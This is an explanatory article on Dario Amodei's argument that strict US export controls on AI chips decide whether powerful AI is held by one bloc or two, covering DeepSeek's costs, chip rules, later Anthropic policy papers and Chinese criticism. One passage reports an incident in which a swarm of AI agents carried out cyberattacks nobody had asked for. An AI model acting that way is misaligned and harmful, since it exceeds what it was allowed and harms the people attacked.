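# Dario Amodei's "unipolar or bipolar world" argument for strict AI chip export controls

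## DeepSeek and US chip controls in January 2025

Dario Amodei's "unipolar or bipolar world" argument is a case for strict US export controls on advanced AI chips. These controls ban or require a licence for foreign sales of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and of the machines that make those chips. Amodei, chief executive and co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, published the argument on 29 January 2025 in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Nine days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones at what looked like a tiny fraction of the cost, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei argued that the controls would largely decide whether only the US and its allies had the most powerful AI (a unipolar world) or China had it too (a bipolar one).

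When Amodei wrote the essay, his company, Anthropic, was competing with DeepSeek through its Claude models. He had also worked on the economics of training for years as a researcher. He had led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI (Willison, 2025).

### The article with Pottinger

The essay was Amodei's second appeal for tighter controls that month. On 6 January The Wall Street Journal published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, which he and Matt Pottinger, US deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, addressed to the incoming Trump administration. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering, and would complete tasks that take people months or years, such as designing weapons or curing diseases. They asked readers to imagine "a country of geniuses contained in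 a data center". They argued that the first nations to build such systems would gain a strategic advantage, and that because gains in AI would likely compound, whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger in the decades after.

Amodei and Pottinger thought the existing controls had slowed China but had loopholes, and wrote that Chinese firms were using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import American chips. They wanted the US government to supply data centres in such countries only if these met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. They also wanted it to track exported hardware and keep the largest data centres in the US and its closest partners. Some sceptics expected buyers to switch to Chinese chips. Amodei and Pottinger replied that Huawei's Ascend series was substantially less capable than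 Nvidia's best chip, and that no noteworthy cluster of Ascend chips existed outside China.

### The H100, the H800 and the H20

The US government had issued the main chip rules in October 2022 and October 2023. Three chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation show the effects of these rules.

The H100 is the standard version. The rule of 7 October 2022 restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Interconnect speed matters because a large training run divides its work among thousands of chips. The H100 exceeded both limits, so Chinese companies could never buy it legally.

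Nvidia made the H800 for China in response. It has the H100's processing power but a slower interconnect, which kept it within the export limits. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, officials had assumed that Chinese customers would have to fall back on a chip from 2017 and that Nvidia would need years to design a new one for China. Industry sources cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* say that Nvidia could slow the interconnect of its older A100 by blowing fuses on the finished chip, and that the H800 needed only minor re-engineering. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, ten months before it acted. Over roughly the year before it acted, Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China, including sales of chips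 with little use in AI.

The October 2023 rule closed the gap. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, regulators conceded that the permitted chips could train models almost as well as cutting-edge ones. The new limits applied to a chip's total processing performance and performance density, so slowing its interconnect no longer exempted it. Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reports that the government announced the rule on 17 October with a 30-day delay, then told Nvidia that it applied immediately. From then on, exporting the H800 to China was also illegal.

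Nvidia responded in November 2023 with the H20. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes it as a modified H100 with advanced memory but fewer processing cores, optimised for inference (running a finished model). It is weaker than the H100 for training. In January 2025 Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China, and Amodei thought the government should ban those sales.

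### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek is a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade and bought 10,000 A100 chips in 2021, before any restrictions. In late December 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model's "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model processes any given piece of text. Of V3's 671 billion parameters, 37 billion are active at a time. This reduces the compute, or computing power, needed to train and run the model. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

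According to the same report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, which the press rounded to $6 million. DeepSeek stated plainly that this figure excluded earlier research and trial experiments.

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The model produced 16 attempts at each question, simple rules scored them, and training made the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this method alone raised the score of a precursor, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition. R1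 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then the leading publicly available reasoning model.

A week later, DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US App Store, and on Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. NBC DFW reported that the loss of close to $600 billion in market value was the largest ever for an American company. Shares in the chipmaker Broadcom and the chip manufacturer TSMC also fell, by 19% and 15% respectively, according to Fortune (2025).

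Investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought, and the same reasoning counted against the controls. If a Chinese company could build a near-frontier model (one close to the most capable in existence) with a small cluster of deliberately weakened chips, withholding the best chips seemed to achieve little. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats an estimate that V3 cost one fiftieth as much as comparable models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that V3 used 2.788 million H800 hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 30.84 million hours on the superior H100 and performed no better. It concludes that export controls cannot completely prevent near-frontier development. The law professor Angela Zhang even argued that the restrictions had spurred China's gains in efficiency.

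### The cost curve

Amodei's reply begins with scaling laws, the finding that a model's abilities improve smoothly as developers put more resources into training it. In his invented example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in cost adds 20 percentage points.

Better methods then "shift the curve". Amodei expressed an improvement in efficiency as a compute multiplier. A multiplier of 2 means that a developer gets the 40% model for $5 million instead of $10 million, and the 60% model for $50 million instead of $100 million. His figures fit a simple formula, where S is spending in millions of dollars and m is the multiplier:

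score = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(m × S)

According to Amodei, every frontier AI company regularly finds efficiency gains of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and rarely about 10x. He guessed that together these gains cut the cost of a given level of ability by about a factor of four each year.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the American models Amodei compared with V3, were up to a year old, so on the usual trend an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less. He put V3 about 2 times lower on the scaling curve, so a model of its quality would have needed only half the money even with the older methods. A cost about 8 times lower (4 × 2) than that of the American models would therefore be "on trend".

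Amodei disclosed only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. V3 was exactly on trend if Sonnet cost eight times V3's $5.6 million, or about $45 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost slightly more than the trend predicts. This is why he called DeepSeek "on-trend at best and probably not even that". These figures also rule out the one-fiftieth ratio, which would require a comparable model to have cost about $280 million.

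The result depends on two estimates by Amodei. The factor of 2 for quality is his own judgement, and he considered it generous to V3. The fourfold yearly fall has better support. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) cited the same rate, and CSIS cited a threefold estimate from the research institute Epoch AI, which would still make a sixfold saving normal. At the yearly rate of 1.68 that Amodei's team published in 2020, the normal saving would be only about 3.4-fold and V3 would look exceptional, but he believed that progress had sped up a good deal since then.

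Amodei was less impressed by R1 than by V3. Developers had only just begun to spend money on reinforcement learning for reasoning, so raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million still brought huge gains. He argued that any company with a strong base model could produce something like R1 for the moment, but that this would stop being true as spending on reinforcement learning climbed into the hundreds of millions. DeepSeek's figures support the first claim. The reinforcement-learning runs for R1-Zero and R1 used 512 H800s for about 198 and 80 hours respectively, together roughly a twentieth of the chip-hours that went into V3.

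### Why cheaper training leads to more spending

Amodei expected developers to use efficiency gains to build better models, whereas the investors who sold Nvidia assumed they would spend less. In his example, a company with a $10 million budget and a twofold efficiency gain can either train the old 40% model for $5 million or keep spending $10 million and reach about 46%. He held that companies nearly always choose the second option, because a more intelligent system is worth so much more, and that they then raise the budget too. He wrote that people go wrong when they think of AI as a single product of constant quality that gets cheaper over time.

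In Amodei's view, DeepSeek's methods made chips more valuable. American companies could apply the methods in DeepSeek's papers to far larger clusters, and a Chinese company with more chips would get more out of each one. He therefore thought the releases made export controls more important than they had been a week earlier.

Spending rose in the following months, as Amodei had expected. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced combined budgets for 2025 nearly 50% above the previous year's record, CSIS reported, and the price of renting H100s from Amazon rose after DeepSeek's publications. The budgets are hard to reconcile with the fear that demand for chips was about to collapse, though they don't prove that efficiency caused the increase, since these companies had already been expanding.

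### One training run and 50,000 chips

Amodei accepted the $6 million figure, though he noted that outsiders could check the model's size but not the amount of text DeepSeek had trained it on. He left aside reports of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He objected to the comparison people drew from the figure, because it covers the cost of only one successful training run. A company also pays for earlier experiments, failed attempts and larger models that are not yet ready.

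Amodei relied on a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips in total, which he valued at about $1 billion. The cluster that trained V3 would be about 4% of those chips. He guessed that the major American AI companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and concluded that its resources were not much more limited than theirs. If DeepSeek did have that many advanced chips, V3 is not evidence that a company can reach the frontier without them.

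The count of 50,000 chips is an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that cited anonymous industry sources, and Amodei said he could not be certain of it. He also corrected his earlier statements in interviews that all 50,000 were H100s. Two days after the essay, Patel and colleagues published the firm's breakdown of about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s, and the rest H20s, many apparently still on order. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. The stock available for AI research in late 2024 may therefore have been well under 50,000, though still many times the size of the V3 cluster. SemiAnalysis estimated total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

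Amodei read this mixture of chips as a sign that the controls were working. The H800s had probably reached China before the October 2023 ban, the H20s were legal, and any H100s must have been smuggled. Without controls, he argued, DeepSeek would have owned only H100s. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the rules. CSIS attributed much of DeepSeek's success to flaws in the government's 2022 rule, which had allowed H800 exports. Its analysts found the claim that V3 ran on H800s credible, because many of DeepSeek's engineering techniques suit chips with a slow interconnect.

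DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. That supports Amodei's view that the controls were having an effect, but it is in tension with his claim that DeepSeek was barely more constrained than its American rivals. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the 2022 rule had allowed, so the model is poor evidence, for either side, of what the stricter 2023 rule could do.

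## Amodei's case for keeping advanced chips from China

Most of Amodei's January 2025 essay discusses DeepSeek, but he called that discussion a preamble. He argues for export controls at the end, saying that the kind of world that follows depends on whether China obtains millions of advanced chips. He developed the argument in a 5 February interview with the podcast host Schneider (2025) in *ChinaTalk*.

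### The premises

Amodei's reasoning rests on five premises:

1. Powerful AI, meaning AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, will require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.
2. It is most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027.
3. Several American companies will have the chips by then.
4. China will not be able to make competitive chips of its own any time soon.
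5. China cannot smuggle in millions of chips without being noticed.

Amodei concluded that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from obtaining chips on that scale, and that they would therefore matter more than anything else in determining whether the world becomes unipolar or bipolar.

The first premise follows from Amodei's view that developers use efficiency gains to build better models. DeepSeek's results, which he considered consistent with the existing trend, did not change that view.

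Amodei discounts Chinese chips largely because he expects powerful AI soon. Schneider raised Nvidia's argument that withholding American chips creates customers for Huawei. Amodei replied that China would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years. The supply chain for chips is deep, and the US also restricts the sale and repair of chipmaking machines. He expected the critical period in 2026 or 2027, or in 2030 at the latest, so he considered a date 10 to 15 years away "almost irrelevant". Someone who expects powerful AI in 2040 could accept his account of the chip industry and still reject his policy.

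Amodei wrote that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but that it is hard to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. He put the cost of DeepSeek's 50,000 chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, a million chips would cost about $20 billion and five million about $100 billion. In the interview he gave a higher figure for a million chips, tens of billions of dollars "approaching 100 billion". Both figures for a million chips are well above the $10 billion he considers hard to hide. He added that a million chips may also be physically difficult to smuggle.

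DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, far short of a million, and only roughly 10,000 of them were H100s that had presumably been smuggled. Amodei therefore did not count DeepSeek as a failure of the controls, because he believed they were never meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips.

Even if all five premises are true, controls are necessary but not sufficient for an American lead. Amodei accepted this, and wrote that companies in democracies would still have to build better models than Chinese companies do. The essay's argument also deals only with chips that China possesses, but a Chinese company can rent chips in a foreign data centre without making or smuggling any. Amodei and Pottinger had raised this problem three weeks before the essay.

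### The two worlds

In Amodei's bipolar world, both the US and China have powerful AI, which brings extremely rapid advances in science and technology. He doubted that the balance would last. Even if the two countries had equally good AI, he thought China could probably direct more talent, capital and attention to military uses. Combined with China's large industrial base and what he called its military-strategic advantages, this could help it take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". He offered no figures for this and did not specify the military-strategic advantages.

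In the unipolar world, only the US and its allies have powerful AI, "at least temporarily". Amodei wrote that it was unclear whether this world would last. He thought it might, because AI systems can eventually help make better AI systems, which would let the country that is ahead improve its AI faster.

His own cost estimate shows how much depends on that feedback. If the cost of a given ability falls by three-quarters each year, a system that needs $20 billion of chips in 2027 would need $5 billion in 2028 and $1.25 billion in 2029, which is close to the amount of trade he thought smugglers could hide. Amodei did not make this calculation, but it suggests that controls alone would delay China by around two years. To remain the sole leader for longer, the US would have to use that time to build a better system.

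Amodei wrote that China could gain an advantage if it got the chips, and he argued for export controls to prevent this. He did not predict a unipolar or a bipolar world, or give odds for either. Windows Central nevertheless presented the essay as a prediction that China would hold a competitive advantage over the US, although the same article also described the unipolar alternative. 404 Media quoted the passage on the two outcomes and objected that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one are not the only options.

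In a footnote to the essay, Amodei wrote that the policy's goal was to prevent China and other authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share the benefits of powerful AI in science, medicine and quality of life. He objected to China's government, which he described as authoritarian, responsible for human rights violations and aggressive abroad. He did not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries. He told Schneider that his view would be "completely different" if China had taken a more liberal path.

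### Time for safety

In the essay, Amodei defended export controls mainly on grounds of national power. He added an argument about safety in the ChinaTalk interview, where Schneider asked how he had come to support a policy aimed at winning an AI race after long warning about the dangers of one.

Amodei answered that an even race would be the most dangerous kind. If the US and China were neck and neck, each would have good economic and military reasons to keep going, and neither could stop to check its systems without falling behind. Opponents of AI safety laws in the US argue that China would jump ahead if American companies slowed down, an argument Amodei called "absolutely correct". But if the US were two years ahead, he suggested, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be in front.

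The US can gain such a lead by speeding up or by holding China back. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, so Amodei preferred to get as much of the lead as possible from export controls. But he said that this "may be futile", that the trade-offs were real, and that the US would probably need some acceleration as well.

Amodei put the largest feasible lead at two years and thought the US should aim for that. Keeping it would also require American companies to stop China from stealing their models, which he called "quite challenging". A thief could run a stolen model fairly easily, though using it to develop the next one would be harder. He hoped US counterintelligence would help, along with AI models that were good at cybersecurity.

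Amodei saw less hope in agreements, because the US and China have no common authority that could bind them both, as US law can bind American companies. He still thought the US should try to cooperate with China, and guessed that treaties or shared goals might make things 10% safer. He said two rival powers would need truly convincing evidence that AI endangered civilisation before they would pause, and he did not think such evidence existed yet. He told people who wanted a pause that their first task was to produce that evidence.

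He also wanted to ban the H20 because developers of reasoning models increasingly rely on inference, including during reinforcement learning, and inference is the task that suits this chip best. He wanted the bans to be as broad as possible without affecting unrelated goods such as games consoles.

Amodei was less worried about Chinese companies renting chips remotely from American providers because, he said, the US can cut off their access at once, whereas a company that owns chips can "make model after model". He acknowledged that a company that rents chips keeps any model it has already trained, and he thought that large-scale renting would have to stop eventually.

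Amodei proposed selling China access to AI models that stay on American companies' servers, to share the benefits of AI without the military power. Chinese customers could use the models to develop cancer drugs or produce energy more efficiently, and the provider would block requests about hydrogen bombs or locating nuclear submarines. This works only if the provider can tell the two kinds of request apart. In the long run, he wanted international rules that would bring the technology to everyone safely. He thought the US would get better terms if it negotiated "from a place of strength", and said the plan was not simply to crush American adversaries.

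### Davos and the return of the argument in 2026

In Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared exporting advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as TBPN Digest (2026) reports. He pointed out that Chinese AI leaders had themselves said the chip embargo was what was holding them back, and he warned that China might develop advanced AI with less concern for safety. He also said that Anthropic had almost never lost a business contract to a Chinese model.

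The comparison to nuclear weapons conveys how dangerous he thinks powerful AI is, but it fits poorly with his 2025 argument. A single nuclear weapon is a grave threat, whereas he thought China could have tens of thousands of advanced chips without the policy failing. Anthropic's record with business customers shows that American models were commercially ahead, but it is little evidence of military power.

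In an essay later that month, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that China was several years behind the US in producing frontier chips in quantity. He thought the critical period for building powerful AI was very likely to fall within those years, and saw no reason to give China's AI industry a "giant boost" then. This version of the argument depends more on how far behind China is than on a particular date.

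### From two worlds to a lead in months

The company restated the argument under its own name on 14 May. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) described two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expected powerful AI to have arrived. Amodei had named 2026-2027 as the most likely period for its arrival. The two forecasts are compatible, but the paper compared the United States and China at a later date than Amodei had.

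In the favourable scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. When American companies release a much more capable model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. The paper's introduction warns of China "even overtaking America", but in the scenario itself Chinese models remain slightly weaker. China gains its advantage by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces and by selling cheap, adequate systems abroad.

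Neither the interview nor Anthropic's paper uses the words "unipolar" or "bipolar". The 2028 scenarios differ in how long China has to wait for powerful AI, whereas Amodei's original worlds differed in whether China had it at all. By the essay's definitions, the favourable scenario is a unipolar world that could become bipolar within two years. The unfavourable scenario is close to the situation in May 2026, when Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". Anthropic was therefore arguing that existing policy would not be enough.

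Anthropic still thought China was far behind in chips. It cited an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Another study estimated that if the US tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic also strengthened the argument that a lead can grow. Developers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better training methods, so a company with more chips also tends to discover more ways of using them well.

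If China had so little compute, Anthropic had to explain why its models were so close. It gave credit to Chinese talent but put most of the weight on loopholes:

- **Remote access.** Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Current US rules cover the sale of chips and not their use from a distance. What Amodei had treated as a lesser concern in February 2025 was now one of the main gaps Anthropic wanted the government to close.
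- **Smuggling.** US prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That is more than the $1 billion Amodei had said could be hidden and less than the $10 billion he thought would be hard to hide.
- **Distillation.** Anthropic accused Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models, a practice Amodei had left aside in his 2025 essay.

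Distillation complicates the original argument most, because if a company can copy some of a model's abilities from its answers, China's access to powerful AI no longer depends only on chip controls. Anthropic replied that distillation also takes a minimum amount of compute, so tighter chip controls would hinder it too. It also wanted separate measures against distillation, including restrictions on access to models. Those restrictions would have to be compatible with Amodei's earlier proposal to sell China the use of models for medicine and energy.

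That July, Anthropic again urged tighter export controls and said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The Chinese company Moonshot then released Kimi K3, a model that anyone could download and that ranked above most American ones. Some supporters of open models blamed Anthropic for pushing the US government towards closed ones. Amodei replied that he opposed selling chips to China and had nothing against open models (*Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models, He's Against Selling Chips*, 2026). He had similarly told Schneider in 2025 that what mattered about a model was how powerful it was.

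### Slowing down without losing the lead

By September 2026 Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He had hoped this same feedback would preserve an American lead. The second was his alarm at an incident in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development among democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

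Amodei's plan still included chip controls. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he used the essay to ask the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access. He linked these controls to pacing as he had for Schneider. According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead.

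The size of democracies' lead over China is therefore critical. Amodei thought that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That would use up the entire 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hoped to secure by 2028, and it is far more than the six months he had proposed to spend in 2025. A lead of several months would be too short, so democracies would need a much longer one or China would have to slow down too.

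Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" because China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard objected that he had not shown how a better model would produce that result, since drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained people. Amodei's 2025 essay partly answers this by including China's industrial base among the reasons to fear parity. But if factories matter that much, a lead in AI models alone gives the US less security than he suggests. Bauschard also warned that China might act before a growing American lead became permanent.

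In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a full stop to AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He summarised his China policy as coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls". In 2025 his understanding was that China showed little interest in talks about AI safety, but in the 2026 essay he welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

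## Criticism of the argument in China

Amodei's 2025 essay may have drawn more attention in China than in the US. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* describes the discussion in WeChat groups of leading Chinese AI engineers, product managers and investors. Many thought Amodei was partly right but had left out important facts, and found the essay small-minded. One remarked that "blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter". By September 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry was taking questions about Amodei at its press conferences.

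### What "unipolar" means in Chinese

Amodei applied "unipolar" to AI, but in Chinese politics the term "unipolar world" (单极世界) suggests American dominance in general, which the Chinese government has opposed for decades. In Chinese, as in English, a pole is a great power. The world was bipolar (两极) during the Cold War and unipolar in the years after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the US had no equal. The Chinese government advocates a multipolar world (多极世界), in which several powers balance one another and none can dictate to the rest.

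That wider reading is fair. Amodei thought that a unipolar world could give America and its partners a lasting advantage in world affairs, not only in AI. He also thought one benefit of closing loopholes in the controls was that it would make such a world more likely.

Chinese officials have made a similar objection using the word "hegemony" (霸权). In July 2026 the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), described American threats to punish Chinese companies for distillation as "AI hegemonism". On 9 September, after three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, the ministry's spokesperson said the US was using state power to protect its technological hegemony and its monopoly on computing power. According to *商务部：中方反对美方在人工智能领域推行科技霸权、搞算力垄断* (尹 2026), the spokesperson said this would mean that only America could win and humanity could not win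 together (只能美国独赢，不能人类共赢), and that a few companies would own resources that everyone should be able to obtain openly and fairly.

Neither statement was about Amodei's essay, but the reasoning applies to his plan, in which one group of countries would acquire the decisive technology first, hold a rival back, and then negotiate with it from strength. Amodei says everyone should share the benefits of AI, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because the US would decide what to share and with whom.

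### An article about Amodei's motives

One early reply circulated in English as GenAI Assembling's *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, and the cryptocurrency site Coinlive published a longer translation. The author accuses Amodei of contradicting himself, fearing DeepSeek's R1 as a commercial threat and courting the US government. The author was shocked that Amodei used the word "unipolar" so openly, only months after he had written about AI ending poverty and curing disease, and reports that many Chinese AI practitioners publicly said they had lost their basic respect for him and for Anthropic.

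The charge of contradiction rests partly on misreadings. The author says that Amodei used an unverified rumour of 50,000 smuggled chips to deny that V3 could have cost $6 million to train. Amodei accepted the $6 million figure and used the 50,000 chips to estimate what DeepSeek had spent as a company. He also didn't say that all the chips were smuggled, only that any H100s must have been. The author accuses him of forgetting the smuggling when he defended the controls, but Amodei discussed it directly.

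The author makes two other claims that Amodei's essay does not support. The first is that Amodei thought DeepSeek's costs were low because it had built on American research, but Amodei credited the V3 team with "genuine and impressive innovations" and took no position on distillation. The second is that Amodei wanted no American chips exported to China, but his essay is about AI chips. The article's later list of the H100, H800 and H20 describes his position better.

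The author also alleges that Amodei contradicts himself by calling many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership "greatly overstated" and then calling export controls vital. The author asks, in effect, why anyone would need a unipolar world if DeepSeek is nothing to fear. But the two claims are consistent, because they concern different years and different numbers of chips. Amodei thought that DeepSeek, with perhaps 50,000 chips, had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older. He feared a Chinese company with millions of chips in 2026 or 2027, which export controls were meant to prevent.

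The essay's claim that DeepSeek was barely more constrained than its rivals is harder to reconcile with its claim that the controls were working. In a footnote, Amodei partly reconciles the two by predicting that the gap in chips would "grow greatly" with the next generation of clusters. His case that controls would hold China back was therefore largely a forecast in January 2025, and DeepSeek's results could not yet confirm it.

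The author's criticism is stronger on R1. Amodei gave the model one paragraph, called it much less interesting than V3 and said that it essentially replicated OpenAI's o1. He suspected that it drew so much attention partly because it showed users its reasoning. He did not mention R1-Zero, which had learned to reason without human feedback. The author reports that some researchers called this an "AlphaGo moment" for language models, after the Go program that beat the best human players, and that OpenAI had acknowledged DeepSeek's findings as independent discoveries. Independent discovery is compatible with o1 having come first, but by saying that R1 replicated o1, Amodei gave DeepSeek little credit for working out the method itself.

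The author attributes this coolness to Anthropic's position in the market. Anthropic had not yet released a reasoning model. Amodei was one of the main inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which R1-Zero did not use. Claude was also among the most expensive models to use, while DeepSeek's models were among the cheapest. Once Anthropic released a new model, customers would ask why its method was better and why the model cost so much more.

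These interests were real. Amodei said he would not focus on whether DeepSeek threatened companies like Anthropic, but he went on to praise Claude's coding and conversational style and wrote that on such tasks there was "just no comparison". Fear of R1 may help explain the timing and tone of the essay, but it cannot explain his policy, because he and Pottinger had called for tighter controls on 6 January, two weeks before DeepSeek released R1.

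The third charge, in Coinlive's version, is that Amodei wanted government business. The author thinks "safety" sells best to the US government, and notes that the White House had backed OpenAI and SoftBank for Stargate, a huge data-centre project that did not include Anthropic. Amodei had also supported a California AI safety bill that most of Silicon Valley opposed, which left him with few allies in the new administration. On this account, he took a hard line on China to win the administration's favour.

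The evidence for this charge is circumstantial, and Anthropic later turned down terms that a company seeking government orders above all else would have accepted. In February 2026 the US defence secretary demanded that Anthropic remove Claude's safeguards to allow unrestricted military use. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that the company refused to enable domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that President Trump then barred it from federal contracts.

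### The engineer's rebuttal

A Chinese AI engineer criticizes the policy itself in a reply that Geopolitechs published in translation, though he agrees with much of Amodei's account of DeepSeek. He thinks any team with enough money and engineering skill could have reached DeepSeek's level in 2024 or 2025, and that DeepSeek got there first. In his view, it pushed existing techniques to their limits but did not invent new mathematics or a new kind of AI.

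The engineer disagrees about what export controls can achieve. He argues that one country can block another from developing nuclear weapons, but that AI develops more like energy, semiconductors or cloud computing. Such industries gradually become a contest over infrastructure, which no export ban can settle. Researchers everywhere build on open papers, shared code and common engineering practices, so he believes DeepSeek could have reached R1-Zero's level without any data from OpenAI. He accepts that controls make the best chips harder to get and may delay some Chinese breakthroughs. In the long run, he expects capital markets, supply chains and China's alternative hardware to make the controls ineffective. He predicts that the US will not monopolise AI and that Europe, Japan and India will also take part in its development.

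This objection is serious because Amodei's two scenarios differ in who has powerful AI when it first arrives. If others can build it a year or two later, being first matters only if the leader can turn that head start into a lasting advantage, which Amodei called only a possibility.

Semiconductors are an awkward choice for the engineer's example of an industry that nobody can block. Ideas spread through papers and code, but the most advanced chips, which Amodei wants to restrict, come from a handful of factories. The engineer also concedes that China could be delayed, apparently without noticing that this supports Amodei, who claimed only that controls could hold China back during a few critical years, not shut it out for good.

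They therefore disagree largely about timing. In January 2025 Amodei expected the critical period in 2026 or 2027. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his September 2026 essay, in which he wrote that tighter measures could widen America's lead over the next three to five years, which he called the window when AI matters most geopolitically. The later that window closes, the more time China has to develop the alternatives that the engineer's argument relies on. Meanwhile, Amodei has likened chip exports to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, which is closer to the comparison the engineer rejected.

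Like the engineer, DeepSeek's founder accepted that the controls hurt. In 2024, he named the chip ban as his company's main problem. Chinese critics can accept this and still think the policy will fail or is unjust.

### State media and the foreign ministry

In 2026 state newspapers repeated the accusation that Amodei's policy serves Anthropic's business. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, responds to Anthropic's May policy paper. It accuses the company of belittling Chinese AI to make its own look better, using political power against competitors and seeking government help to sell its products abroad. It cites a price comparison in which Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. It also notes that Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical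 analysts at salaries of up to $295,000, and suggests that the company cut its prices instead.

The prices show why Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competition, but they provide little evidence about whether chip controls work or whether a Chinese lead would be dangerous. The reporters said explicitly that they were not assessing the merits of Anthropic's proposals.

*瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), a Global Times commentary carried by the Beijing Daily (北京日报), attacked Amodei's September essay more broadly, calling his plan a "Cold War script". It said he wanted to take China by the throat (卡脖子, a common phrase for cutting off key technology) and widen the gap before negotiating a joint slowdown on conditions. The commentary argued that nobody can manage AI's risks without China, because it is one of the largest and most open suppliers of the technology. It also argued that splitting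 the industry in two would make mistakes more harmful and loss of control more likely.

Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology policy observer, told the Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. The two aims are logically compatible, since rivals often negotiate while competing. In practice, though, China would have to accept a slowdown after the US had deliberately put it behind, with no guarantee that it could ever catch up. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) what cooperation on safety would look like if the US also restricted China's access to compute. Amodei argues that a larger lead gives democracies room to slow down and a stronger position in talks, but his critics expect the restrictions to make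 China less willing to talk.

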